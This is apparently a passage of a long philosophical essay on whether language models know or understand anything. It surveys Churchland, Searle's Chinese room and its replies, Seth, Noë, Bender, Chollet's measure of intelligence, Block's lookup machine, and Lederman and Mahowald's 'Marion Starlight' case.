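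In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, Paul Churchland (1981) argued that science would abandon the idea of beliefs, as it had abandoned phlogiston. As Protevi (2016) summarises the paper, everyday talk of beliefs and desires is a theory, called folk psychology, but the theory is false and the things it names don't exist. Churchland complained that folk psychology explains almost nothing about sleep, memory or mental illness, and that it has barely improved since the ancient Greeks.

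On this view, deflationists about models are right that the model doesn't believe that Paris is the capital of France, but the woman doesn't believe it either. The person and the model are on a par, though not in the way that people who make the mechanism argument usually hope. To compare them, neuroscientists and computer scientists would have to find new concepts for whatever the two systems do have.

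The obvious objection to Churchland is that he seems to believe that there are no beliefs. He replied that this assumes the theory he was attacking. By the same reasoning, a defender of vital spirits could argue that anyone who denies they exist must have none, and must therefore be dead. His reply seems fair. A better reason to resist his view is that folk psychology works so well in daily life. If you know a friend believes her train leaves at six, you can predict roughly when she'll be at the station without knowing anything about her neurons.

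*Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) reports a less drastic claim that Patricia Churchland made in 1980. She held that most of the information-carrying states of the nervous system aren't like sentences that a person accepts or rejects. She also expected a theory of human information processing to be a special case of a theory that covers organisms in general. Someone who agrees with her can still use "know" as a rough summary of what a person can say and do. But if knowing that Paris is the capital of France requires an inner state with the structure of that sentence, researchers may not find one in a brain. They may not find one in a language model either, since it has only vectors between the sentences it takes in and the sentences it produces.

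## The view that a computer program is the wrong kind of mechanism

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) asked whether a machine could think and answered that one obviously could: "We are precisely such machines." He believed that physical processes in the brain cause a person's understanding, so he did not dispute the mechanism argument's claims about people. But he denied that a computer could understand anything just by running a program.

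Searle was attacking a position he called *strong AI*, which holds that a computer with the right program literally understands things, and that the program explains how people understand them too. He didn't object to using computers as tools for testing theories of the mind. His example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but people who are asked answer no. Schank's program could do the same because it contained information about what usually happens in restaurants. Supporters of strong AI concluded that the program understood the story.

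### The Chinese room

Searle tested this claim by imagining what it would be like if his own mind worked that way. He knew no Chinese, so he pictured himself locked in a room, running a Chinese version of the program by hand:

1. People outside give him a batch of Chinese writing. They call it a script, but to him it is squiggles.
2. They give him a second batch, which they call a story, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. He can follow the rules because they identify each symbol purely by its shape.
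3. They give him a third batch, which they call questions, with more rules that tell him which symbols to hand back.
4. He gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.
5. The same people also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way.

To a reader outside the room, the man's Chinese answers are as good as his English ones. But he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. He has done everything a computer does when it runs the program. Searle argued that if running the program gives the man no understanding of Chinese, it gives the computer none either.

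The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* traces the argument to two premises, that brains cause minds and that syntax (rules for handling symbols by their form) doesn't suffice for semantics (what the symbols stand for). A computer that receives "2 plus 2 equals?" will type "4", but Searle thought that it didn't know "4" means four, and that any meaning the symbols have comes from the people who write the program and read its output.

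Unlike the restaurant script that Schank's team wrote, a language model's weights aren't written by hand. This difference doesn't affect Searle's argument, which he meant to cover every possible program. The man in the room could look up a vector for each Chinese token, multiply it by the model's matrices and hand back the most likely next token. A model with 100 billion weights does roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions for each token, so at one per second, without sleep, he would need more than 6,000 years per token. Searle could fairly reply that working faster wouldn't teach the man any Chinese. But the slowness is a reason not to put much trust in our intuitions about the room, because we picture a man leafing through a rule book, which looks nothing like the process he is supposed to be carrying out.

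### Does the whole room understand?

When Searle presented the argument at Berkeley, people objected that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the stored symbols and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. This objection, called the *systems reply*, fits the mechanism argument well, because a person can know about Paris even though no single neuron in their brain does.

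Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Some defenders replied that the man's head would now contain two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle thought the two weren't remotely alike, because the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. The only reason to credit the Chinese one with understanding, he argued, is that it gives the right answers, and the dispute was about whether right answers are enough. He added that if taking in inputs, transforming them and producing outputs were enough for understanding, stomachs would understand things too, since they do all three.

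Searle was right that good answers don't prove understanding, but the man's ignorance doesn't prove that the system lacks it either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a reversed version by the philosopher David Cole, who imagined that each of his own neurons was conscious and knew what it was doing. The neurons would find it hard to believe that their squirting chemicals at one another was producing someone who understood English, and they would be wrong. If the man memorised the rules, the program would run in his head, but he still might not be aware of anything it understood.

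Whether following a program seems enough to have an ability also depends on the ability. In 1948 Turing described a "paper machine", a set of written instructions for playing chess that a person can follow without knowing the game. If a man in a room used it to beat you, it would be odd to say that nothing had played chess. Most people find it much less odd to say that nothing in Searle's room understands Chinese.

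The systems reply blocks Searle's proof but doesn't establish that any system understands anything. To get further, the two sides would need to agree on what makes a symbol mean something to the system that uses it, and then look for that inside the system.

### Cameras and water pipes

Searle's critics at Yale suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs. They argued that a robot that could see and pick up a hamburger would understand the word. Searle pointed out that this *robot reply* gives up part of strong AI, because his critics admit that handling symbols isn't enough when they add causal connections to the world. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands back move the legs, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before.

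His first answer seems correct, and it means the robot reply doesn't help a chatbot that has received only text. In his second answer, he again looks for the understanding in the man. Someone who believes that a symbol means *hamburger* because hamburgers reliably cause it won't be troubled that a worker inside the robot hasn't been told what it means. The robot story doesn't settle whether such causes can supply meaning, because that depends on the correct theory of meaning.

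The *brain simulator reply* comes closest to the mechanism argument. Suppose a program simulates every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker as she reads a story and answers questions about it. According to this reply, anyone who denies that the machine understands the story must also deny that she does.

Searle imagined replacing the machine with a set of water pipes in which each connection corresponds to a synapse. A man with an English rule book opens and closes the valves until the Chinese answers come out. Searle said that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and that it would be absurd to think they do so jointly. He argued that the simulation reproduces the pattern of firing but leaves out whatever enables real neurons to produce mental states.

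A plumbing system that understands stories sounds absurd, but so does a brain that understands them, as with Leibniz's mill. Searle therefore needs to say what brain cells have that pipes lack.

Searle admitted that if a robot had a simulated brain and acted just like a person, people would be unable to resist crediting it with a mind until they learned that a program accounted for what it did. We credit dogs with minds partly because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise, and partly because they have eyes, noses and skin like ours.

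### The brain's causal powers

According to Searle, the pipes lack the brain's *causal powers*. He compared understanding with lactation and photosynthesis. A computer simulation of lactation doesn't produce milk, because milk comes from a particular kind of chemistry, and he thought that understanding similarly comes from the biology of the brain. He allowed that Martians with brains of some other material might understand things, and that engineers who duplicated the right causal powers could build a machine that did. He considered which materials would work to be an empirical question, like whether something other than chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis.

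This makes Searle's conclusion narrower than people often suppose. He argued that running a program doesn't *by itself* produce understanding, since the same program could run on water pipes, or on a computer that Joseph Weizenbaum had described building from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. But a chatbot is a program running on chips, which have physical properties of their own. To show that it understands nothing, Searle would also need to show that the chips lack the powers required for understanding, and he never said what those powers are or how to test for them. A chemist can test for photosynthesis by checking for sugar, but the obvious test for understanding is whether the system answers sensibly, and Searle had ruled that test out.

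Searle also argued that a simulated rainstorm doesn't leave anyone drenched, so we shouldn't expect simulated understanding to be real understanding. A comment on *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, a LessWrong post, gives the counterexample of a simulated calculator, which does add numbers. The storm analogy therefore works only if knowing is more like raining than like adding. Searle would have said that even a real calculator doesn't understand what it is adding, but that repeats his claim about syntax, and the rainstorm analogy adds no support for it.

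### Understanding and consciousness

Searle's 1980 argument was about understanding and intentionality, but by 2010 he described its conclusion as being that implementing a program isn't enough for "consciousness or intentionality". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the original argument doesn't directly support this change, which reflects the close connection he later drew between understanding and consciousness. Someone who rejects that connection could hold that a program might understand language without being conscious, or that a robot might be as conscious as a dog without understanding any language.

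If knowledge requires consciousness, any doubt about whether machines are conscious is also a doubt about whether they know anything. That requirement seems too strong, because a woman in a dreamless sleep still knows that Paris is the capital of France. A defender could say that she counts as knowing it only because she can consciously recall it when she wakes. This weaker requirement would still exclude a machine that is never conscious, but it needs a separate argument because the Chinese room doesn't establish it.

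### Minds that depend on life

Searle never said what the brain's special powers were. The neuroscientist Anil Seth has a proposal, at least for consciousness. He argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that consciousness may be limited to living things, and he develops the idea for general readers in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026).

Seth starts from how differently brains and computers are organised. Engineers designed computers so that software would be separable from hardware, and a program should do the same thing on any machine that can run it. Nothing pushed evolution towards such a separation. A neuron is a living cell that constantly repairs itself and regenerates the materials it needs to survive, and these activities are mixed up with its signalling. Seth cites work by Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels suggesting that some neurons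 fire spikes to protect themselves from harmful by-products of their own metabolism. Such a spike seems to be part of both the brain's program and its upkeep. Seth concludes that it is hard, and perhaps impossible, to separate what a brain does from what it is.

A program also differs from a living cell in how it depends on time. A program is a sequence of steps, and it would still be the same program if a million years passed between two of them. A living cell has to resist decay from moment to moment to remain a living cell.

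Seth then connects life with feeling through predictive coding. Some of the input the brain predicts comes from inside the body, and these predictions help keep things like heart rate and blood oxygen within safe limits. Seth suggests that emotions and moods are what this regulation feels like, which would explain why we experience them as things going well or badly. The regulation extends to the chemistry of each cell. A language model also predicts its input, but it has no body to keep alive.

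Seth says this is a minority view and that he has no conclusive argument for it. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, calls the view indispensable to a balanced science of AI consciousness but objects that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems. One of Seth's own examples illustrates this objection. Adrian Thompson used a procedure modelled on evolution to design circuits on reprogrammable chips. Some of the circuits worked only because of where their parts were relative to the power supply, and others depended on the temperature of the room. Their function depended on their material, as a neuron's does, but they were made of silicon and were not alive. Another commentary, *Diverse Intelligence*, calls it "very unlikely" that anyone can set convincing limits on what consciousness could be made from.

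Most of this concerns consciousness rather than knowledge. Seth distinguishes consciousness, which is about being, from intelligence, which is about doing, and he allows that AI systems can claim "intelligence in some form". Even if the link between metabolism and feeling is real, it wouldn't rule out a model knowing the capital of France. Seth also mentions that some aspects of mind may be computational even if consciousness isn't.

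Seth doesn't concede that models know things, however. He lists understanding among the qualities that people too readily project onto machines, and he thinks it presumptuous to assume that algorithms account for the rest of cognition. His point about software and hardware would bear on knowledge if knowing something depended on the detailed chemistry of a person's cells. Some abilities may depend on such details. But in the moving-dots experiments, the brain seems to decide by keeping a noisy, continuous running total. A digital computer can only approximate that total, yet with small enough steps it chooses left or right about as accurately. So a process can be non-computational in Seth's strict sense without its exact physical form making much difference to what it achieves, and he would have to show that physical form matters more for knowing than it does for this kind of decision.

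### Replacing neurons one at a time

A thought experiment usually associated with the philosopher David Chalmers suggests that consciousness doesn't depend on what the brain is made of. A surgeon replaces one of your neurons with a silicon device that responds to every possible input exactly as the neuron did. The rest of your brain works as before, so your behaviour doesn't change. The surgeon then replaces the other neurons one by one until your whole brain is silicon, and you still behave the same way. If you were conscious at the start and aren't now, your experience must have vanished at some particular neuron or faded away while you went on describing it as before. Both seem hard to believe, so it seems easier to accept that the silicon brain is conscious.

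The same argument can be made about knowledge. If your neurons were replaced one by one, you would still say that Paris is the capital of France, book the right train and correct anyone who said Lyon. It is hard to identify a neuron whose replacement would have ended your knowledge.

Seth reports two objections. The philosopher Ned Block thinks that the story begs the question. If consciousness depends on the material, your experience does change as the operation proceeds, and you might not notice, because your experience can change without your experiencing the change. Others, including the philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao, doubt that the devices are possible. Nitric oxide, which neurons use for signalling, drifts freely through cell membranes, so a replacement would have to detect it at an enormous number of places. If a neuron spikes to deal with its waste, its replacement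 would need a silicon metabolism to produce the same spikes. Without exact replacements, your behaviour might change, and then it wouldn't be puzzling that your experience had changed too.

Seth thinks this defeats the thought experiment at its first step. In his view, we learn little about the actual world by imagining things we have good reason to believe can't happen in it, so he would not be persuaded by a defender who asked him simply to imagine that the devices exist.

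This reply works better against arguments about consciousness that rely on perfect copies than against the argument about knowledge, because keeping a fact doesn't require an exact copy of a neuron. Brains tolerate a good deal of disruption, as the monkeys with a silenced patch of cortex showed. But the monkeys recovered by using other living neurons, so this shows that the brain can do without particular cells, not that silicon could replace them.

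The thought experiment has a more basic limit when applied to chatbots. The silicon brain would keep the organisation of a human brain, cell by cell, and a language model has nothing like that organisation. Even if the silicon brain knows everything you know, that shows only that silicon isn't a barrier to knowledge. A language model could still be the wrong kind of mechanism because of how it is organised.

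### Machines with nothing at stake

The philosopher Alva Noë goes further than Searle or Seth. He claims in *Rage against the machine* (2024) that computers don't do anything at all, not even compute. In his view, people write, play chess and compute *with* computers, as they do sums with a pencil, and any intelligence involved belongs to the users and inventors.

Noë's reason is that people and animals act because something bothers them. He writes that with us there is always "a pebble in the shoe", and that without this kind of disturbance there would be no goals, no language and no world to care about. Learning the piano, for example, is a struggle with a machine that is awkward for the hands, and musicians make art out of resisting it. Conversation involves similar friction, because speakers constantly question each other's words, ask what the other person meant and argue about how to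 talk, which changes the language. A child at a chess tournament may be so anxious that she feels sick, and Noë thinks the possibility of that feeling is part of what makes chess a human game. A chess program has no concerns of its own and makes moves in a game that exists because of ours.

Noë's description of human life is persuasive, but its bearing on knowledge is less clear. People know plenty of things that don't matter to them. Someone might know the capital of France only because it came up in a quiz. Noë could answer that she can have idle knowledge because she is already a creature with needs, and such a creature has a world that facts can be about. On this answer, she must care about something to know anything, but she need not care about each fact she knows. Noë's examples show how thoroughly concern runs through human activities. They don't show that concern is necessary for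 holding true information and using it correctly, which a critic might decide to call knowledge.

He also says that computers invent no new games and no new language. Those claims are about what computers produce, so they could be false even if a computer's moves mattered only to people.

### Does the comparison belittle people?

The linguist Emily Bender objects to the comparison because she thinks it dehumanises people. After she and her colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", people began asking how they could know that she wasn't one herself. Bender (2024) writes in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of ‘AI’* that she won't have conversations with people who don't take her humanity as an axiom. She uses "dehumanisation" for a failure to perceive someone as fully human, any act that expresses or implies this failure, and the experience of being perceived or treated this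 way.

Bender draws on an analysis by Alexis Baria and Keith Cross of the metaphor that the brain is a computer, which technologists also reverse by describing the computer as a brain. Baria and Cross think people who use the metaphor understate the mind's complexity, overstate the computer's wisdom, and rank people by how closely they match a machine-like ideal of reason. In a lecture, Bender (2026) quoted the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who complained in 1985 that people who describe machines in human terms start describing humans in mechanical ones. He wrote that educational theorists had treated Pavlov's dog as capturing the essence of mankind, when it captured only a tiny part of being a dog.

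Bender mixes moral and factual objections in her response to Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google. He cited the writings of blind and Deafblind people to argue that no single sense is necessary for forming concepts, and suggested that language models might therefore be forming concepts too. Bender objects on moral grounds that this dehumanises disabled people by likening them to something plainly not human. She also identifies a factual gap in his argument, which is that he can't show that models have inner lives and relationships as people do. If a Deafblind woman has concepts, then sight and hearing aren't necessary for them, but she has touch, a body and other people to talk to, and any of these might be necessary.

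Bender's main factual claim is that language models learn only from the form of language, without access to what it means, and can't learn what isn't in their training data. She also says that human knowing grows out of relationships, culture and experience, and that the "knowing" in AI systems is cut off from all of these. Whether these claims are true doesn't depend on how much harm the comparison does. Bender can reasonably refuse to discuss whether she is a parrot, since the question is insulting, but her refusal isn't evidence about whether a model knows things.

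The moral objection has a good answer, at least when someone makes the mechanism argument carefully. Explaining how a person does something doesn't make it any less of an achievement. If neuroscientists worked out how a violinist's brain times her bow strokes, she would play just as well and have the same rights. One of the argument's premises is that she knows things, so the argument can't be an attempt to show that she doesn't.

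The reply doesn't cover every version of the comparison. Saying that a person is made of neurons doesn't limit what the neurons might do together, but calling her a stochastic parrot is an insulting claim about what she can do. Dijkstra's complaint about Pavlov's dog was about this second kind of comparison, since the theorists had replaced a rich ability with a poor one and called it an explanation.

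Comparing brains to computers might have bad effects even if the comparison is accurate. Bender describes online platforms that supply human labour for AI systems and identify each worker only by a number, which encourages customers to treat people as interchangeable pieces of software. If the comparison makes it easier to treat people this way, there is reason to use it carefully.

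## The view that storing knowledge is not intelligence

Someone can accept that all cognition is mechanism and still think that a language model isn't intelligent. For example, Ann and Beth might drive across the same city every day. Ann has memorised every turn of ten routes, while Beth knows how the streets connect. They usually do equally well, but when the council closes a bridge, Ann is stuck and Beth finds another way. Both rely on neurons and have accurate knowledge of the city, but Beth can use hers in a new situation. Critics who say that storing knowledge isn't intelligence think that a language model is like Ann.

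These critics can grant that brains are machines, that models hold true information about Paris, and even that some future machine will be intelligent. Chollet argued on the podcast Mindscape that language models will never be truly intelligent in the usual sense, although other approaches to AI might produce intelligence. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) deny that today's large models are intelligent agents. But they see no reason in principle why an artificial system couldn't perceive the world and revise its picture of it, since human brains do. Pointing out that brains are mechanisms therefore doesn't answer these critics. Like Searle, they think models are the wrong kind of mechanism, but the fault they find should affect what a model can and can't do.

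### Skill and what it cost to acquire

Chollet defined intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) because he thought AI researchers were measuring the wrong thing. In the 1970s, many people believed that playing chess well required the full range of human reason. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the best player in the world, but it could do nothing except play chess. People plan and reason to play chess, but a machine can play well by taking shortcuts.

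A later example is OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years of play. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

Chollet concluded that developers can buy skill in two ways that require no intelligence from the system. They can build in the answers, or they can supply so much training data that few surprises remain. His definition therefore compares the skill a system reaches with the information it needed to get there. It has five main parts:

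- *Skill* is how well the finished system performs a task, averaged over many tests.
- *Scope* is the range of tasks that count. Nobody is good at everything. People are good at finding the shortest route through a few towns, for example, and bad at finding the longest. Chollet recommends comparing machines with people on tasks that matter to people.
- *Priors* are the relevant information a system has before it starts learning the task.
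- *Experience* is the relevant information it receives while learning, counting only what is new to it at the time.
- *Generalisation difficulty* is how far the tests demand something beyond what worked in training.

He measures the last three by the lengths of computer programs. H(S) is the length of the shortest program that produces S, and H(S | X) is the length of the shortest program that produces S with X as a free input. Let S be the shortest program that passes the tests, T the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples, and A the system as it was before training. Then

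priors = [H(S) − H(S | A)] / H(S)

difficulty = H(S | T, A) / H(S)

For experience, Chollet works out how much each new piece of data could shorten the program that the learner still needs, adds this up over the whole of training, and divides by H(S). Each task then contributes roughly

value × skill × difficulty / (priors + experience)

where "value" is how much we care about the task. A system's intelligence is the average of these contributions over its scope. (The full formula also allows for the different courses of training that a system might go through.)

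Suppose two systems get the same score on a task, one after ten examples and the other after ten million. Set value times skill at 1, difficulty at 0.2 and priors at 0.5 for both. Each of the fast learner's ten examples supplies a twentieth of the information in the solution, and it absorbs all of it, so its experience is 0.5. The slow learner has to see each piece of information 200 times before absorbing it, so its experience is 200 times as great. The rest of its ten million examples are irrelevant or repeat what it has already absorbed, so they don't count.

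| | Ten examples | Ten million examples |
|---|---|---|
| Value × skill | 1 | 1 |
| Difficulty | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Priors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Experience | 0.5 | 100 |
| Contribution to intelligence | 0.2 | about 0.002 |

On this task the fast learner is rated about a hundred times as intelligent as the slow one, despite their equal scores. The real gap may be wider, because the slow learner's ten million examples probably cover most of what the tests contain, which makes generalising easier. If its difficulty is lowered to 0.02, its result falls to about 0.0002. If the simplest program that does best in training also passes the tests, the difficulty is zero and the task contributes nothing, however high the score.

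These numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to get, since no general method can find the shortest program for a task. Chollet says that other definitions may be valid and that he wants his to be useful rather than the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, accepts that acquiring skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this is all people ordinarily mean by the word.

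The definition also makes chatbots hard to classify. In Chollet's terms, a network that has finished training on a game is a "skill program", the unintelligent product of an intelligent process, and the intelligence belongs to the system that generated and trained it. A chatbot with fixed weights looks like a skill program, but it can also pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which looks more like the intelligent process.

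### A machine that stores every conversation

Could a system hold a conversation as well as any person without being intelligent at all? In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that it could. By "intelligent" he meant capable of thought or reason, rather than cleverer than someone else. He imagined a machine that works roughly as follows:

1. Its programmers write out every conversation of up to an hour in which one side always replies sensibly, whatever the other side types.
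2. A judge types a remark. The machine finds a stored conversation that begins with this remark and types the next line.
3. The judge answers. The machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines so far and types the fourth.
4. It carries on like this until the hour is up.

The judge can't expose the machine, because the programmers have already prepared a reply to anything the judge might type, and the machine only looks it up. Block concluded that any intelligence in the replies belongs to the programmers, and therefore that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. Chollet makes a similar point about a chatbot that runs on hand-written rules.

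Block thought that a system could be intelligent without working as we do. He imagined Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose psychology rests on quite different mechanisms. He wrote that denying their intelligence would be "crude human chauvinism". His argument excludes some mechanisms but doesn't require the human one.

In a reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami (2005) agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner workings. He compares it to a man who woos a woman with poetry that a friend whispers to him. The comparison is apt, but the woman hears only good poetry. She has to find out how the man came by the words to discover that they aren't his own, which seems to be Block's point.

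No real language model is a table of this kind. With a list of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^100, or about 10^470, possible strings of 100 tokens (about 75 words of English). Nearly all are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would be 10^100 sensible strings, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. A training set of ten trillion tokens contains at most about 10^13 strings of that length. So when a model gives a sensible reply to a new paragraph, it has almost certainly not found that paragraph in a table.

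This doesn't damage Block's argument, which requires only that the machine be conceivable. But it means nobody can dismiss a chatbot by calling it Block's machine.

### Filling the gaps between stored cases

A system can also store far fewer cases and treat each new case like the most similar one it has stored. Chollet points out that such a program could master any video game if its developers recorded enough situations and attached a suitable move to each. In 2019 he thought the evidence put deep learning models in this category. They could reach any level of skill, but only if the training data densely covered the situations they would face.

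The statistician Cosma Shalizi, one of Farrell's co-authors, gives a related account of language models in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025). He describes attention as a kind of smoothing, which means estimating something from similar cases when exact matches are missing. Attention determines which different-looking contexts the model treats as alike, which lets it respond sensibly to a prompt that never appeared in its training text.

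In one of Chollet's own examples, interpolating from stored cases works better than compressing them into a short rule, which suggests that interpolation is not a poor substitute for thinking. A program has to label numbers, given that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". One of the shortest rules that fits is "positive numbers are true". The next number is −0.1, and its correct label is "true", so the rule fails. A program that stores both numbers and copies the label of the nearer one succeeds, because −0.1 is 0.25 away from 0.15 and 0.65 away from −0.75.

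How much a program can do by interpolating depends on what it treats as similar. If it only compares words, it will confuse "the dog bit the man" with "the man bit the dog". But if it grouped a problem about gravity with one about electric charge because both forces weaken with the square of the distance, it would be doing a good part of what we expect from a physicist. So even if a model does interpolate, critics still need to find out what it treats as similar.

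### More with less

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) think that human intelligence consists largely in finding compact ideas, such as the inverse-square law, and carrying them by analogy into new fields. They contrast this with *capability*, which is being able to do a task. A calculator contains many efficient methods for arithmetic, but it can't connect them or modify one into something new. A mathematician may well be bad at sums but can explain more and more with a few basic ideas, which Krakauer and colleagues call doing "more with less". They think that language models have at most shown capability, and that their capability will often exceed ours, as a calculator's does.

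In the Machine Learning Street Talk interview *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), David Krakauer argued that people confuse knowledge with intelligence when they talk about AI. He said that current models do less with more because they need astounding amounts of data.

Researchers have sometimes treated sudden improvements in larger models as a sign that something deeper has emerged. On three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion weights scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%. Some jumps like this turn into smooth improvements when researchers use a finer measure of success. Krakauer and colleagues also argue that a jump in scores doesn't show that the network has reorganised itself. They want evidence of a particular kind of mechanism, in which the network uses a simpler internal description that predicts its behaviour without reference to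 individual weights.

Some of their other reasons are weaker. They see little reason to expect intelligence from models because developers have trained them only for capability, but intelligence wasn't a goal of evolution either. They also count energy use against models. If a mathematician's brain burned twice as much sugar as her colleague's, we wouldn't think her theorems showed any less intelligence. Chollet makes energy an optional addition to his measure, which seems a better way to treat it.

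### Libraries and card catalogues

Farrell and colleagues compare large models to earlier inventions for passing on and organising what people know, such as writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price leaves out a lot, but it usefully sums up the situation of thousands of buyers and sellers, none of whom needs to understand the whole economy. In their view, a large model does something similar for recorded culture. When you ask a chatbot to help with a job application, you are really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants whose letters it has summarised, and with the workers who rated its answers.

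Farrell and colleagues argue that such technologies depend on people who can do what the technologies can't. People perceive a changing world, act on it, build new models of it and set themselves new goals. If nobody came up with anything new, there would be nothing worth passing on. Large models, by contrast, "have no conception of truth and falsity", which is why they make things up. Farrell and colleagues don't expect more data and computing power to change this.

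Shalizi thinks that worrying about language models turning into uncontrollable intelligences makes about as much sense as having nightmares about library card catalogues going feral. He borrows a distinction from the historian Jacques Barzun, who used "intelligence" for something that belongs to an individual and dies with her, and "intellect" for the shared store of symbols, methods and conventions that intelligent people leave behind. Intelligent people invented the alphabet, which is now part of intellect. Millions of people who could never have invented it have learned it, while Charlemagne, though intelligent, never learned it. Shalizi thinks that models have learned nearly all our formulas and templates, so they offer access to stored intellect rather than new intelligence.

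However, another of his stories shows how much a system can do with a few stored rules. In January 1956 the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had written a program called Logic Theorist, but their computer was on back order. So they copied the program's rules and the axioms of logic onto index cards, which they handed out to graduate students and to Simon's wife and three children. Each person carried out one subroutine, or supplied the contents of one part of the memory, when called on. Together they proved the theorems they were set. None of the cards contained these proofs, whereas a card catalogue can only direct you to a proof that someone has already written. If a language model runs procedures of that sort, the catalogue is a poor comparison, even though people wrote everything the model learned from. The comparison is even worse when the model can also use tools to act.

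### Names that no library contains

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) defends the library view and then describes a problem for it. A library has no beliefs, but its books are still about things. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet. A photocopy of the page also refers to him, even if it was made by accident, because a chain of causes connects it to what the biographer wrote. Lederman and Mahowald call meaning acquired in this way *derivative*.

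Language models also write new sentences, which a photocopier can't do, but Lederman and Mahowald show that this doesn't by itself refute the library view. They imagine a simple program that takes a sentence and swaps the names in it for other names from its texts. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564". That sentence is new and false but still meaningful, because its words get their meaning from human authors and the program preserves the sentence's structure. A language model plausibly does something like this on a much larger scale. It learns from intelligible text and produces more of it, and it would presumably write gibberish if developers trained it on gibberish.

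But a model can also coin a name. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, make up an unrelated name for that person, and state true facts without revealing who it was. It described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, defended the rights of the third estate in a famous pamphlet, joined the Committee of Public Safety, and died by execution during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. It can't have inherited that reference from the training text if, as seems likely, nobody had ever called Robespierre by it. Their second case is harder still for the library view. A model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names the parts and describes the picture using those names. Here the things with names didn't exist before either. (They expected models to manage this but didn't test it.)

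Perhaps people still supply the reference at some other point. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- *The people who rated the model's answers in training.* But a model without this training can also write meaningful text, and could probably do the naming task well enough.
- *The makers.* A thermometer can report a temperature that nobody has ever thought of, because its maker intended the numbers to stand for temperatures. But if one team built a model to chat and another built the same model to measure how probable sentences are, it would be strange if only the first model's names referred to anything.
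- *The user who wrote the prompt.* But a random process could have produced the same prompt by chance, and "Marion Starlight" would apparently still refer to Robespierre.
- *The reader.* Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising. Their worry is that a reader would understand the same words just as well if the wind had blown them into the sand, where they would mean nothing.

A defender of the library view could also say that "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre only because the surrounding sentences describe him, and that those sentences have derivative meaning in the usual way. But this seems to go beyond what a library does, since no library makes up a name and then keeps using it for the same person.

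Lederman and Mahowald think it simpler to suppose that the model *intends* the name to stand for Robespierre. They appeal to *interpretationism*, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if supposing so explains its behaviour well. Gravity explains a falling apple at least as simply as a desire to reach the ground would, and it predicts more. But "she wants a coffee" explains what a person does far more simply than an account of her cells would. Supposing that the model means Robespierre likewise predicts how it will answer further questions. For example, it should describe Arras if asked where Marion Starlight was born. If its answers started to fit Danton instead, the explanation would look much worse.

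One conversation with GPT-4 is weak evidence, and interpretationism is controversial. Lederman and Mahowald claim only that anyone who gives it some credence should become more confident that models have beliefs and intentions. They also say that rabbits and spiders have beliefs and intentions. So their cases count against the library comparison, but a critic who relies on Chollet's definition can accept all of them and still say that models learn inefficiently.

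### What people have stored

Human intelligence also depends on stored knowledge. Psychologists distinguish *fluid* intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, from *crystallised* intelligence, the abilities people acquire through experience, such as reading and writing. Many intelligence tests measure both, and people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others.

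Chollet wants to leave crystallised abilities out of tests for AI because he thinks they are hard to tell apart from skills. His test, ARC, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. It avoids language and relies on knowledge people seem to have from birth or soon after, for example, that objects persist and that small numbers can be added.

The amount of text that models learn from is a good reason to treat them differently here. A ten-year-old with an unusually large vocabulary has heard and read roughly as much as her classmates, so she has probably learned more efficiently than they have. A language model with the same vocabulary has processed trillions of tokens, so we can infer very little from its vocabulary about how efficiently it learns.

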